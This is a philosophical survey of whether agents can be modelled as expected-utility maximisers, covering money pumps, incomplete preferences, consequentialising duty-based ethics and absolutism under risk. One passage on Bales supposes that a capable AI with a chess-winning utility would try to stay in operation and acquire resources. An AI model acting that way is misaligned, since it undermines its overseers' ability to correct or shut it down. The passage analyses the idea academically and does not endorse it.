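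The claim about pumps fails for Continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. We can get such an agent to pay a penny to escape a risk of C, whether the risk is 10%, 1% or 0.01%. That may be a bad bargain, but the agent escapes a real risk each time, so it isn't certain to lose. Bales thinks a capable system could well be like this, for instance if it were designed to prevent suffering and assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. Dropping Continuity would give us a weaker theory, which would imply even less about what the system will do.

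Bales challenges the idea that capable agents avoid money pumps by observing that successful organisations often don't. For example, the three members of a company board might rank three plans differently. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies compete fiercely and still let their boards vote, presumably because these cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages. Bales offers this only as a reason for doubt.

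Bales argues mainly by weighing the benefits of immunity to money pumps against its drawbacks. To run a pump on an agent, a swindler must know its preferences and have the goods to trade, and a swindler who can't run one can still lie to the agent or threaten it. Immunity is therefore less useful than it seems. It also takes effort that developers could spend on improving the system in other ways, and satisfying the axioms across finely described situations may take more computation than any system can manage.

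A system that designs its own successor has a further reason not to give it transitive preferences. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it must drop one of these, say by making the successor prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that the threat of exploitation pushes systems some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in the situations they are most likely to face. This is close to Grace's view that coherence arguments exert a force on behaviour.

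### Agents that cannot compare their options

Elliott Thornley's objection concerns Completeness. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. John Wentworth's example is a pair of friends who have to share a pizza and may each veto any exchange. Both like sausage best and cheese least. Of the other three toppings, John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either of those two, because John would veto a switch to anchovy and David would veto a switch from it.

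No utility function over toppings fits the pair's preferences. If having no preference between two toppings meant that they had equal utility, mushroom would have the same utility as anchovy, and anchovy the same as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

An agent with such preferences and no vetoes could trade its way to something it likes less than what it had. It might give up pepperoni for anchovy, since it doesn't prefer either, and then give up anchovy for mushroom for the same reason, even though it prefers pepperoni to mushroom. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up pepperoni, it would refuse the mushroom. Its preferences remain incomplete, and it never ends up with a topping it likes less than one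 it could have kept.

Wentworth once held that incomplete preferences need not leave an agent worse off, but he now argues that such an agent misses gains. Suppose that on 40 evenings the two friends have mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and on 80 other evenings they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy, and David vetoes every swap to pepperoni. They could agree that John will give up his veto and David will give up his on half the occasions, chosen by a coin toss. On average, they would then swap 40 mushroom pizzas for anchovy and 40 anchovy pizzas for pepperoni. They would eat as much anchovy as before, but 40 mushroom pizzas would have become pepperoni, which both of them prefer. Wentworth concludes that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to commit themselves to more complete ones, until a utility function describes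 them.

Thornley's policy does not secure these gains, because it only specifies what the agent must refuse. But Wentworth's argument works only for agents who can bind themselves in advance and who know roughly which offers to expect. The two friends must also agree about those expectations. Where these conditions hold, an agent has a reason to complete its preferences. There are many ways to complete them, though, and the friends' resulting utility function depends on how they bargain.

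Bales suspects that a money-pump argument against incomplete preferences does succeed for his purpose of modelling how a system behaves, whereas Thornley is interested in whether the system really decides by maximising expected utility.

Bales argues that even if capable systems satisfied all four axioms, we could predict nothing from that alone. A theorist can fit a utility function even to an agent that pays to trade in a circle, by including the time in each outcome and supposing that the agent likes each item best when buying it. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also stress that we can learn little about a system's goals from expected utility theory alone.

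Restricting the utility function again makes prediction possible, but Bales notes that we must also restrict the agent's beliefs, since strange enough beliefs can also make any act look sensible. Suppose we had grounds to think a system assigns one unit of utility to every game of chess it wins, no matter when or where, and that its beliefs are fairly accurate. We could then expect it to try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both would help it win more games. Those grounds might come from studying how developers train present systems, or from an argument that successful agents tend to have simple goals. Bales sees some merit in the view that such knowledge would be more useful than the expected utility model itself, though he would keep the model as one of several.

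## Can acting from duty be described as maximising utility?

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that economists who define preference by choice leave no room for acting from duty. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you miserable and you try to stop it for that reason, you act from sympathy. If you feel no worse off yourself but think that torture is wrong and try to stop it, you act from commitment. People who act from sympathy are still looking after their own well-being, since it depends on someone else's, but those who act from commitment may choose something they know to be worse for them. Sen thought this could amount to choosing against one's own preference.

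Sen told a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains but, when asked, says he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that the first boy has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. This is a good reply if the first boy would have taken the small apple because he enjoys seeing his friend with the large one. But if he would have taken it only because he thought he should, the reply is bad, because he wanted the large apple all along. A theorist who defines preference by choice has to side with the second boy, because the first boy would choose the small apple in either case and so counts as preferring it.

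### The polite guest

In a later example from Sen (1993), a rule of good manners does affect the pattern of choices. Suppose a guest likes cake but never takes the largest slice on the plate. If the host offers a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. If the host also offers a large one, the guest takes the medium one. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, use a version of this case to show that some reasonable norms do not correspond to any ranking of the options.

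The guest's first choice requires u(small) > u(medium), and the second requires u(medium) > u(small). No utility function over slices can satisfy both. An economist who saw only the first choice would wrongly conclude that the guest prefers small slices, and would then make a wrong prediction about the plate with three slices.

A theorist can repair the description by treating the other slices on the plate as part of each outcome. The small, medium and large slices could score 1, 2 and 3 points for size, with 5 points subtracted from the largest slice on offer. When only the small and medium slices are on offer, they score 1 and −3. When all three are on offer, they score 1, 2 and −2. In both cases the guest picks the slice with the highest score.

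These scores would fit a guest who dreads looking greedy and is avoiding that unpleasant feeling. They would also fit a guest who wouldn't feel embarrassed at all but acts from commitment, because he thinks it rude to take the largest slice. So the repaired utility function gets the choices right but still doesn't capture Sen's distinction.

### Rewriting a promise as an outcome

Moral philosophers have developed this kind of repair into a general method called consequentialising, which rewrites a duty-based theory as a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts. James Dreier does this by counting whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory among the act's consequences. This requires a broad notion of an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to include everything that would be the case if the agent did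 the act. The outcome of breaking a promise then includes the breach itself as well as the disappointment it causes.

Suppose Nora could prevent five other people from breaking their promises by breaking her own, but she refuses. If every breach has a value of −1, keeping her promise leads to an outcome worth −5 and breaking it leads to one worth −1, so a maximiser would break it. But we could instead give Nora's own breach a value of −10 and leave everyone else's at −1. Keeping her promise is then still worth −5 but breaking it is worth −10, so her refusal maximises this utility function.

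The usual justification for the unequal values is that people have a special responsibility for their own promises. A bystander has no reason to share Nora's ranking, and neither does Otto, one of the five, whose function gives −10 to his own breach and −1 to Nora's. The values are therefore relative to the agent, and there is no longer a single ranking of outcomes that everyone should use.

Nora may also reject what the figure of −10 implies. If breaking her promise would prevent eleven breaches by others, keeping it would be worth −11 and breaking it −10, so the function would rank breaking it higher. An absolutist would refuse to break it however many breaches she could prevent, so no finite value will work unless that number has a limit. Dreier suggests giving the duty absolute priority by ranking outcomes first by the agent's own breaches, and considering everything else only when these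 are equal.

### Nora's own later promises

Nora may also refuse to break one promise now, even if breaking it would prevent her from breaking several later. Suppose her car needs a repair that will take a day. The garage can do it on Tuesday, when she has promised one friend a lift, or on Wednesday, when she has promised lifts to five. On Monday she books it for Tuesday, because one broken promise is better than five. On Tuesday morning the garage rings and offers to take the car on Wednesday. Her friend is waiting, and Nora thinks she must not break a promise that is due now. So she moves the repair, although this means breaking five promises tomorrow.

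If every breach of Nora's own is worth −10, her decision on Tuesday doesn't maximise utility, since letting down one friend is worth −10 and letting down five is worth −50. It does if a breach today is worth −10 and a later one −1, because moving the repair is then worth −5. But we can't fix the values at −10 for Tuesday and −1 for Wednesday, because Nora should then have booked the repair for Wednesday in the first place. On Monday she ranked one breach on Tuesday above five on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she reversed that ranking. Her values therefore have to be relative to the time of choosing as well as to her.

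A commenter under the forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* argues that describing a strict ban on lying takes a new utility function at almost every moment. If tomorrow's lies already had infinite weight today, the agent would have a reason to lie today to prevent them. Another commenter replies that one function is enough for an agent who can always be sure of not lying. That seems right, but such an agent would never face a choice like Nora's on Tuesday.

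Dewey's construction would still provide a single function for the whole week. It would give 1 to the history in which Nora books Tuesday, changes the booking and lets five friends down, and 0 to every other history. This fits everything she does. But it scores the history with five broken promises higher than the one with a single broken promise, which is an odd ranking to attribute to a conscientious person.

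### A theorem and its limits

Oddie and Milne (1991) proved in *Act and value* that consequentialising works for a very wide range of theories. Nair lists their assumptions in *A Fault Line in Ethical Theory*. There are finitely many agents and times, though there may be infinitely many possible worlds. At any time an agent has finitely many available acts, each with finitely many possible outcomes that have definite probabilities. The ranking of outcomes must be transitive and meet some similar structural conditions. Under these assumptions, for any set of verdicts about which acts are required and which are permitted, there is some way of assigning values to outcomes so that maximising expected value yields those verdicts.

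Nair objects that the theorem doesn't show the values measure how good the outcomes are. A perverse theory might say that people should always do what has the worst expected result. By the same reasoning, some assignment of values makes this theory yield any verdicts we like, but nobody would count that in its favour.

An example of Nair's shows how far a ranking that fits the verdicts can be from a ranking by goodness. Two strangers, A and B, have each hired three assassins to kill three people. Each can push a button that helps decide how many of the assassins are called off. The numbers of murders are:

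| | B does not push | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A does not push | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 3, B: 0 |
| A pushes | A: 0, B: 3 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Whatever B does, A is responsible for one fewer murder if A pushes, and the same is true of B. Under a constraint against murder, each of them should therefore push, even though this adds to the total number of deaths. A single ranking that yields these verdicts must place both outcomes in which one person pushes above the outcome in which neither does, and the outcome in which both push above those two. The ranking runs from two deaths at the bottom, through three, to four at the top, so we could use the number of deaths as the utility function.

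Nair argues that no such ranking could be a ranking by goodness, because it violates the very modest principle that if everyone ought to prefer one outcome to another, the first is better. A and B both ought to prefer committing one murder each to committing two each, yet the ranking places the second outcome higher. Separate rankings for A and B would avoid this result but would give up a single standard of what is good.

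Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, looked for theories that resist consequentialising altogether. Brown takes the outcome of an act to be an entire possible world, and takes consequentialism to be the claim that a single complete ranking of worlds determines what is right in every choice. He proved that a theory's verdicts fit this claim if and only if they meet three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which worlds are right to choose from a given set does not depend on who is choosing.
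- No moral dilemmas: every choice contains at least one right option.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong in some choice that contains both, y is never right when x is available.

Nora's theory violates agent neutrality. Suppose that in one world Nora breaks a promise and Otto keeps his, and in another, Nora keeps hers and Otto breaks his. If each had to choose between these worlds, Nora should choose the second and Otto the first.

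Some absolutist theories violate the condition about dilemmas. If Nora has promised to be in two places at once and every breach is absolutely wrong, then all her options are wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many worlds always has at least one world at the top, and consequentialism says that choosing it is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier answers that any theory with such verdicts is implausible anyway. One could also let some worlds be incomparable, so that no world is at least as good as all the others. Brown replies that a world is still one of the best if no other is better, and that a consequentialist can't call choosing it wrong.

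Brown's example of a violation of dominance is a theory that requires people to do well enough rather than as well as possible. An option is right if it contains at least 0.8 times as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose three options contain 100, 80 and 120 units. The threshold is 96, so the options with 100 and 120 are right and the one with 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the threshold falls to 80, and the option with 80 becomes right even though the one with 100 is still available. The polite guest violates dominance too, because the small slice changes from the wrong choice to the right one when the large slice is removed.

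The failure of agent neutrality matters least to the question of whether an individual has a utility function. Utility functions in decision theory belong to individuals, so Nora and Otto can each have their own. Brown asks whether there is one thing, the good, that everybody ought to maximise. He considers ranking pairs of a world and a person, so that the same world can be better for Nora to choose than for Otto. But too many such rankings fit the verdicts, since nobody ever has to choose between Nora's position in one world and Otto's position in another. Howard disagrees with Brown in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that a consequentialist can accommodate constraints while keeping a single agent-neutral standard of value.

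A theory can violate agent neutrality or dominance only if the same options appear in more than one choice, but a single dilemma violates the other condition. Brown assumes that any agent could face any finite set of worlds, and admits that this is unrealistic. If no two people could ever face the same worlds, agent neutrality would rule nothing out. Oddie and Milne's theorem must somehow exclude cases where two people face the same worlds, because no single assignment of values could satisfy both Nora and Otto if they had to choose between the same two worlds.

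Theorists can make Herb's circular preferences among shares consistent by including in each option the whole situation in which he chooses it. Dietrich and List show that the same method can remove the limits set by agent neutrality and dominance. The theorist can then rank whatever the theory permits in each situation above whatever it forbids. Like Dewey's function, the result is a cheap representation, and Dietrich and List call it completely uninformative because it only restates the theory's verdicts.

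### What follows if the verdicts are the same?

Suppose that Nora's duties and some plausible-looking ranking agree about every act. Dreier thinks the two theories then differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. He relies on Philippa Foot's suggestion that we have no idea of a good state of affairs independent of our moral theories. If "better" only means "more worthy of choice", then every moral theory requires people to choose the better outcome, and everyone is a consequentialist.

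Douglas Portmore recommends the rewriting for another reason. He is strongly attracted to the idea that an agent is always permitted to bring about the best outcome. Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total happiness, is consistent with this idea but has unacceptable implications, such as that we may kill an innocent person for a slight gain in happiness. Many duty-based theories avoid these implications but are not consistent with the idea. Portmore hopes to keep both the idea and the acceptable verdicts by consequentialising one of these theories. He agrees that two theories with the same verdicts can still differ in how they explain them.

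S. Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that these two defences are incompatible. Portmore says the rewritten theory is more attractive than the original, but if Dreier is right, they are the same theory, so neither can be more attractive.

Schroeder replies to Portmore that the rewriting may also lose an attractive explanation of why an act is wrong. Someone might find it more convincing that the act is wrong because it fails to respect another person than because it leads to a worse outcome. The new values can also be hard to believe. In Nora's case, we would have to accept that breaking a promise on Tuesday is ten times as bad as breaking one on Wednesday, and that this will have changed by Wednesday. Schroeder recognises that a defender of Portmore might still find the rewriting worthwhile despite these problems, and that it is hard to argue anyone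 out of such a judgement.

Schroeder argues against Dreier that "good" need not mean "worthy of choice", using a theory that Robert Nozick once sketched. Under this theory, people should maximise the happiness of all living beings but never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and more for one being can make up for less for another, whereas an act either violates the ban on sacrificing people or doesn't. A believer in this theory therefore has a good reason to call only happiness "goodness" and to treat the ban as something else that affects what we should choose.

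Schroeder also describes wrong acts with good results, which are easy to miss in a single ranking. If a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, many deontologists would say that the act is wrong even though its results are better than those of leaving the children alone. A ranking that reproduces this verdict has to place the vaccination below every permissible option, perhaps just below the least good of them. Giving slightly too little to charity might end up in the same place. The ranking correctly identifies both acts as wrong, but it doesn't show that the vaccination would have done more good than the permissible alternatives.

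Paul Hurley objects to Portmore that we can also rewrite theories in the opposite direction. Suppose a Kantian holds that an act is right if and only if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add that an act shows such respect if and only if it maximises pleasure, we have a Kantian theory with the same verdicts as utilitarianism. According to Schroeder, Hurley argues that theories rewritten in terms of duty can be just as attractive as Portmore's. Dreier could accept this, since he thinks the choice between the two formats is only a matter of convenience. But Hurley's objection shows that equal verdicts give us no reason to prefer the maximising format. If Nora's refusals were enough to show that she is a maximiser, a utilitarian's choices would also be enough to show that the utilitarian acts from respect for humanity.

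Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, also objects that a reason to do something is different from a reason to bring it about that one does it. Nora's reason to give her friend a lift is that she promised. On the rewritten account, her reason is that a world in which she keeps her promise ranks above the alternatives, so she treats her own act as an outcome to bring about. Hurley borrows an example from Derek Parfit in which a vicious gangster pays for his coffee out of self-interest. A virtuous customer also pays. Both do the right thing, but for very different reasons, and a theory that only identifies the right act doesn't distinguish between them. Hurley thinks a theory of ethics should identify the reasons people ought to act on.

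Other philosophers use the rewriting purely as a tool. Seth Lazar consequentialises his own duty-based theory so that he can apply decision theory to cases in which the agent lacks information. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele build similar models of duty and virtue, but admit that the models misrepresent or obscure the justifications such agents would give. This use of a utility function avoids Hurley's objection because it makes no claim about why anyone acts. Schroeder worries that the format still influences the people who use it. For example, economists who compare health programmes usually agree that the distribution of benefits matters, but the simplest calculations only add the benefits up. Schroeder thinks this has probably made health care decisions less sensitive to distribution than most people would want.

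### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List propose a format that includes reasons as well as verdicts. It describes a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which others. They developed it from their earlier work on explaining people's actual choices, so it can describe agents as well as theories.

Let K be a situation and N(x, K) the set of those properties of option x that matter in K. Write S ⊵ T if the set of properties S weighs at least as much as the set T. Then option x is right in K if and only if

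N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every option y available in K.

An option has some properties in every situation, such as the weight of a slice of cake, and others only in some situations, such as being the largest slice on the plate. Both kinds matter to the polite guest, who ranks any other slice above the largest one, and ranks the others from biggest to smallest. This explains why the guest takes the small slice from a plate of two and the medium slice from a plate of three. The medium slice counts as the same option on both plates, so it need not be redescribed as two.

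Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist if the only properties that matter are those an option has in every situation. The guest's norm is not consequentialist in this sense. Their definition is stricter than those of Dreier and Portmore, who also allow properties that depend on who is choosing.

The format can distinguish theories that agree about every act. Dietrich and List illustrate this with egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own interest. One egoist might say that Nora's welfare matters when Nora chooses and Otto's welfare matters when Otto chooses. Another might say that the chooser's own welfare matters, whoever is choosing. Both theories imply the same acts, but the properties that matter vary from person to person only in the first.

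The same is true of promises. Consider choices in which an agent can either break one promise or let n other people break one each. Here are three accounts of what the agent should do:

| Account | Which properties matter | How they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Personal values | In Nora's choices, how many promises Nora breaks and how many everyone else breaks; in Otto's, how many Otto breaks and how many everyone else breaks | −10 for each breach by the named person, −1 for each other breach; the higher total wins |
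| Shared values | In everyone's choices, how many promises the chooser breaks and how many other people break | −10 for each breach by the chooser, −1 for each other breach; the higher total wins |
| Two duties | Whether the option breaks a promise to prevent fewer than ten breaches; whether it keeps a promise when breaking it would prevent more than ten | An option with neither property outweighs any option with one of them |

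All three accounts require the agent to keep the promise if n is below ten and to break it if n is above ten. If n is ten, they permit either. No choice of this kind, by Nora or anyone else, could show which account is correct.

The accounts still give Nora different reasons. When n is five, the total on both accounts with values is −5 if she keeps her promise and −10 if she breaks it. On the account with personal values, this is because her own breaches have special weight in her choices, as Otto's do in his. On the account with shared values, it is because everyone should give special weight to their own breaches. The account with two duties involves no total. On that account, she must not break a promise to prevent only five breaches. Frances Kamm has proposed that constraints can work this way, with their limits built into their content. A ban on killing, for example, could be an absolute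 ban on killing to save fewer than fifty people.

Dietrich and List compare this situation to science, where rival theories can explain the same observations. Some philosophers regard scientific theories as instruments for predicting observations, and think the choice between theories matters little if their predictions are the same. Dreier views moral theories similarly. Others believe that at most one of the rival theories is true, and Dietrich and List think that anyone who takes moral reasons seriously should say the same about ethics.

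Dietrich and List's format can also represent any set of verdicts if any property may matter. The theorist can use properties such as "being option x in situation K" and let them outweigh one another in whatever way yields the right verdicts, but the resulting representation explains nothing. Dietrich and List therefore recommend deciding in advance which properties could be reasons, for instance by admitting only those that are natural, simple or salient to human beings. All three accounts of Nora's promises could pass such a test. To find out which of them describes her, we would need to know what she considers when she decides.

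## Does the description still work when duties meet risk?

Nora refuses to break her promise even when doing so would prevent five breaches by other people. Assigning her own breach a utility of −10 fits this refusal, and so does assigning it −1,000. The difference matters when she is unsure of the facts. Suppose she vaguely remembers promising a friend a lift this afternoon and has no way to check. Keeping the afternoon free has a utility of 0, and going to the beach has a utility of 2 if she made no promise. If a breach is worth −10, going to the beach maximises expected utility as long as the probability that she promised is below 1/6. If a breach is worth −1,000, that probability must be below 1/501.

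Nora may have her own view of how large a risk of breaking a promise is acceptable, and her utility function has to match it. This view doesn't follow from what she thinks about acts that are certain to break a promise. Lee-Stronach points out in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a position on acts with certain results implies nothing about acts with uncertain results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should surely prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

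Risk is a harder test for a utility function only if the outcomes stay fixed. Brown's conditions for consequentialising a theory concern choices between whole worlds, so they don't cover gambles. Oddie and Milne's theorem does cover gambles, but it guarantees a fitting set of values for any verdicts. It must therefore allow a death in one gamble to count as a different outcome from the same death in another. To really test whether a utility function can describe duty-based agents, we have to rule this out for now and treat killing an innocent person as the same outcome however probable it was.

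### Infinite disvalue and strict priority

Large enough benefits would outweigh any finite disvalue assigned to killing, so no finite disvalue seems to suit an absolutist. Many theorists therefore give killing a utility of minus infinity.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, tests this model on Gary, who has an absolute duty not to kill anyone and wants to drive to work. Suppose his well-maintained car has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. The model gives killing a utility of minus infinity. Multiplying that by any positive probability still gives minus infinity, so that is the drive's expected utility. Driving a dangerously unsafe car has the same expected utility, and so does running someone over on purpose. If staying at home also carries a tiny risk of killing someone, all of Gary's options are equally bad and any of them is permissible.

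The number of people he might kill makes no difference either. Barrington imagines a car whose battery powers the safety system for the world's nuclear weapons, so that a crash would kill billions. On this model, driving it is no worse than driving any other car. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, describes a further problem for models that also assign a utility of plus infinity to fulfilling an absolute duty. If an act has some chance of fulfilling such a duty and some chance of violating one, its expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

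Giving duty strict priority, as Dreier suggested, avoids these problems. Each outcome gets one number for duty and one for everything else, and the agent uses the second only to break ties in expected duty value. Philosophers call this ordering lexicographic, because dictionaries use a word's second letter only to order words with the same first letter. Gary can now prefer the safe car to the unsafe one. But he will stay at home if that makes him even slightly less likely to kill someone, whatever he could achieve at work. Barrington quotes the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who says people in this position would have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move".

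Lee-Stronach nevertheless counts strict priority among the workable forms of absolutism. One condition is that some acts that risk wrongdoing must be permissible. Strict priority meets it easily, because even the least risky option often carries some risk. Barrington goes further and requires that ordinary benefits should sometimes justify a slightly greater risk, which strict priority never allows.

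A common fix is to ignore very small probabilities, but the result then depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. In another of Barrington's examples, two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile and ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray. Boris's would then hit a building with 100 civilians in it, so he must not fire. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 civilians in one and 101 in the other. Each of these possibilities has a probability of 0.002, so she ignores both and may fire. Ignoring small probabilities also leaves Gary indifferent between his well-maintained car and a self-driving car that is even safer and costs no more to use.

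### The two skiers

An absolutist could instead set a limit on the probability of violating a constraint. The limit has to be above zero, or hardly any act would be permissible, and below certainty, or hardly any act would be wrong.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that thresholds lead to inconsistent verdicts. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless we shoot the skier first. It is right to shoot a skier who means to kill, but absolutely wrong to shoot one who doesn't know about the danger. Suppose we may shoot only if the probability that we kill no innocent person is at least 0.95. Each skier has a 0.96 probability of being guilty, independently of the other, so we may shoot the first and we may shoot the second. But the probability that both are guilty is 0.96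 × 0.96, or about 0.92, so we may not shoot both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, replied on behalf of theories that base duties on individual rights. Each skier has a right that we not shoot if that skier is too likely to be innocent. The pair has no right of its own, so the figure of 0.92 is irrelevant and we may shoot both. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, objects that this reply works only if we owe the duty to each particular person. If the duty is not to kill an innocent person, whoever that is, then shooting both skiers is still too risky.

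Tarsney also thinks we may shoot both, because a constraint applies to one choice at a time. Deontologists already refuse to trade a breach today against later ones, as Nora did with her lifts, and Tarsney argues that they should likewise assess each shooting separately rather than assign a value to the two together. Even if we could hit both skiers with one bullet, we would still be making two choices, since we could have chosen to hit only one.

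However, suppose the only available shot would hit both. We then have a single choice with a 0.92 probability of killing nobody innocent, and we must let all twenty people die. Tarsney acknowledges that this is very counterintuitive. As with the polite guest's choices, no utility function over these outcomes can fit both verdicts. Shooting both skiers would have to score higher than sparing both when separate shots are possible and lower when they are not, although the possible deaths and their probabilities are the same.

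Tarsney uses a chain of cases to argue that absolutists will have to accept something equally odd wherever they draw the line. Suppose a person may take a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then presumably a thousand people may each do so independently, although the probability that at least one innocent person dies is now about 0.99996. It would be strange if one person were not allowed to take the same thousand risks over a lifetime. She may then also take them all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that triggers them all. In the next case, there is only the master button. Then suppose the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, and finally that she knows their names. If every step is acceptable, she may kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, and absolutism is false. Tarsney thinks the least implausible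 step to reject is the removal of the separate buttons, since it turns a thousand choices into one.

### Knowing that an act is safe

According to Tarsney, Yoaav Isaacs suggests in *Duty and knowledge* (2014) that a person may choose a morally risky option only if they know that it would not be an act of a forbidden kind. Under this rule, Nora could go to the beach if she knew that she had made no promise, but a high probability that she had made none would not be enough.

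How much this differs from a threshold depends on what knowledge requires. Tarsney considers the rule closely related to the threshold view if knowing something requires being sufficiently confident of it. If knowledge requires a probability of at least 0.95, we might know that the first skier is guilty and know that the second is guilty, but we could not know that both are, so the inconsistency would return.

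Barrington mentions another view of knowledge, on which whatever a person knows has a probability of 1. If we know that each skier is guilty, the probability that both are guilty is also 1, and we may shoot both. If the probability is only 0.96 for each, we may not shoot either. This view makes even infinite disvalue workable. If Gary knows that he won't kill anyone on the way to work, the probability of a killing is zero, so the infinite disvalue doesn't affect his decision.

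Barrington replies by supposing that Gary knows there is a small chance, say one in a billion, that someone has secretly swapped his car for the unsafe one. It is then hard to maintain that the probability of his killing someone is zero. But surely he may still drive if the chance of a swap is small enough, so requiring knowledge of safety is too strict.

Lee-Stronach and Seth Lazar, the latter in *Duty and Doubt*, both say that Isaacs does not ultimately endorse the knowledge-based approach. The rule is therefore best treated as a proposal that Isaacs explored, not as his own account of duty.

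### Putting a cap on benefits

Benefits can outweigh any finite disvalue only if their value can grow without limit. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) examines the view that we should save one life rather than spare any number of people a mild headache. An ordinary utility function can represent this view if each further headache we prevent adds less value than the one before, and the total never reaches the value of a life.

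We can treat the constraint against killing in the same way. Suppose the total value of all benefits can approach 100 but not exceed it, and an outcome in which the agent kills someone has a value of −1,000. The agent will never kill for certain, because no benefit could make up for it. Now suppose an act has a probability p of killing someone and otherwise produces benefits worth almost 100, while doing nothing has a value of 0. The act's expected utility is close to

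(1 − p) × 100 − p × 1,000 = 100 − 1,100p,

which is positive when p is below 1/11. Greater risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. For benefits worth only 10, the limit is 10/1,010, or 1/101, so the agent takes smaller risks for smaller rewards.

Lee-Stronach proves that an absolutist who maximises expected value must give up separability, the principle that every good adds the same value whatever else is true of the act. If each extra beneficiary always added the same amount, enough beneficiaries would outweigh a killing. A critic can fairly ask why helping one person should matter less because others also benefit. Lee-Stronach answers that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong in the process, an idea he traces to Immanuel Kant's claim that happiness has moral worth only on condition of a good will. This explains why benefits lose value when they come from killing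 someone, but not why they should lose value when nobody is wronged and there are simply many of them.

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, regard infinite value as untenable, because then no benefit could outweigh any risk to a life. A cap on the value of insignificant things seems more promising to them, since it permits orderly trade-offs between those things and risks to life. But Barrington adapts one of their cases into an objection to caps. Suppose saving lives also takes priority over making money. The value of lives saved must then have a cap too, because an absolutist about killing would not kill one person, however many others that would save.

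Suppose the first life saved is worth 1 million units of value, the total value of lives saved is capped at 5 million, and a dollar is worth 1. Gary runs a charity, and if he turns up at work today he will save 5 million lives. He can drive his usual car, or a car that removes carbon from the air and will save one more life but costs a dollar more to run. After the first life, the other 4,999,999 can add at most 4 million units in total, or about 0.8 each on average. Each life adds less than the one before, so the extra life is worth less than 0.8, which implies that Gary should keep the dollar. This is absurd, since he will save the 5 million lives whichever car he takes.

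A defender could tell Gary to consider only the difference between his options and leave out the lives he will save in any case. That gives the right answer, but the value of saving the extra life then depends on the alternatives, so Gary would no longer be maximising one utility function over outcomes.

The cap on benefits affects the acceptable level of risk in a similar way. Suppose the world already contains benefits worth 99.9 on the scale that ends at 100, and they will remain if the agent does nothing. The most beneficial act can add only 0.1, so the agent should accept at most a 1 in 11,000 risk of killing someone. It seems odd that a person should have to drive more carefully because strangers elsewhere are doing well. The function can avoid this by counting only benefits that the agent produces, but then someone who had already done a great deal of good would have to be more careful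 than everyone else.

A cap on benefits doesn't remove the problem of the two skiers either. Suppose total benefits are capped at 100 and each killing counts for −1,000. If an act has a 1 in 20 chance of killing someone and otherwise produces benefits worth 90, its expected utility is 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.5, so the agent should do it. But ten such acts together have an expected disvalue of 500, and their benefits can't exceed 100, so the agent should refuse the package. Lazar gives an everyday example in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. One person may drive to the shop for popcorn, but if enough people do so for long enough, they are sure to kill someone for the sake of a trivial benefit. Lee-Stronach accepts that the capped approach needs a principled account of whether to evaluate acts one at a time or in sequence.

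### Other ways to treat risk

Tarsney defends a threshold using stochastic dominance rather than expected utility. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both are equally likely to pay at least $1, but only the first can pay $2. It is hard to see what reason anyone could have for choosing a dominated option.

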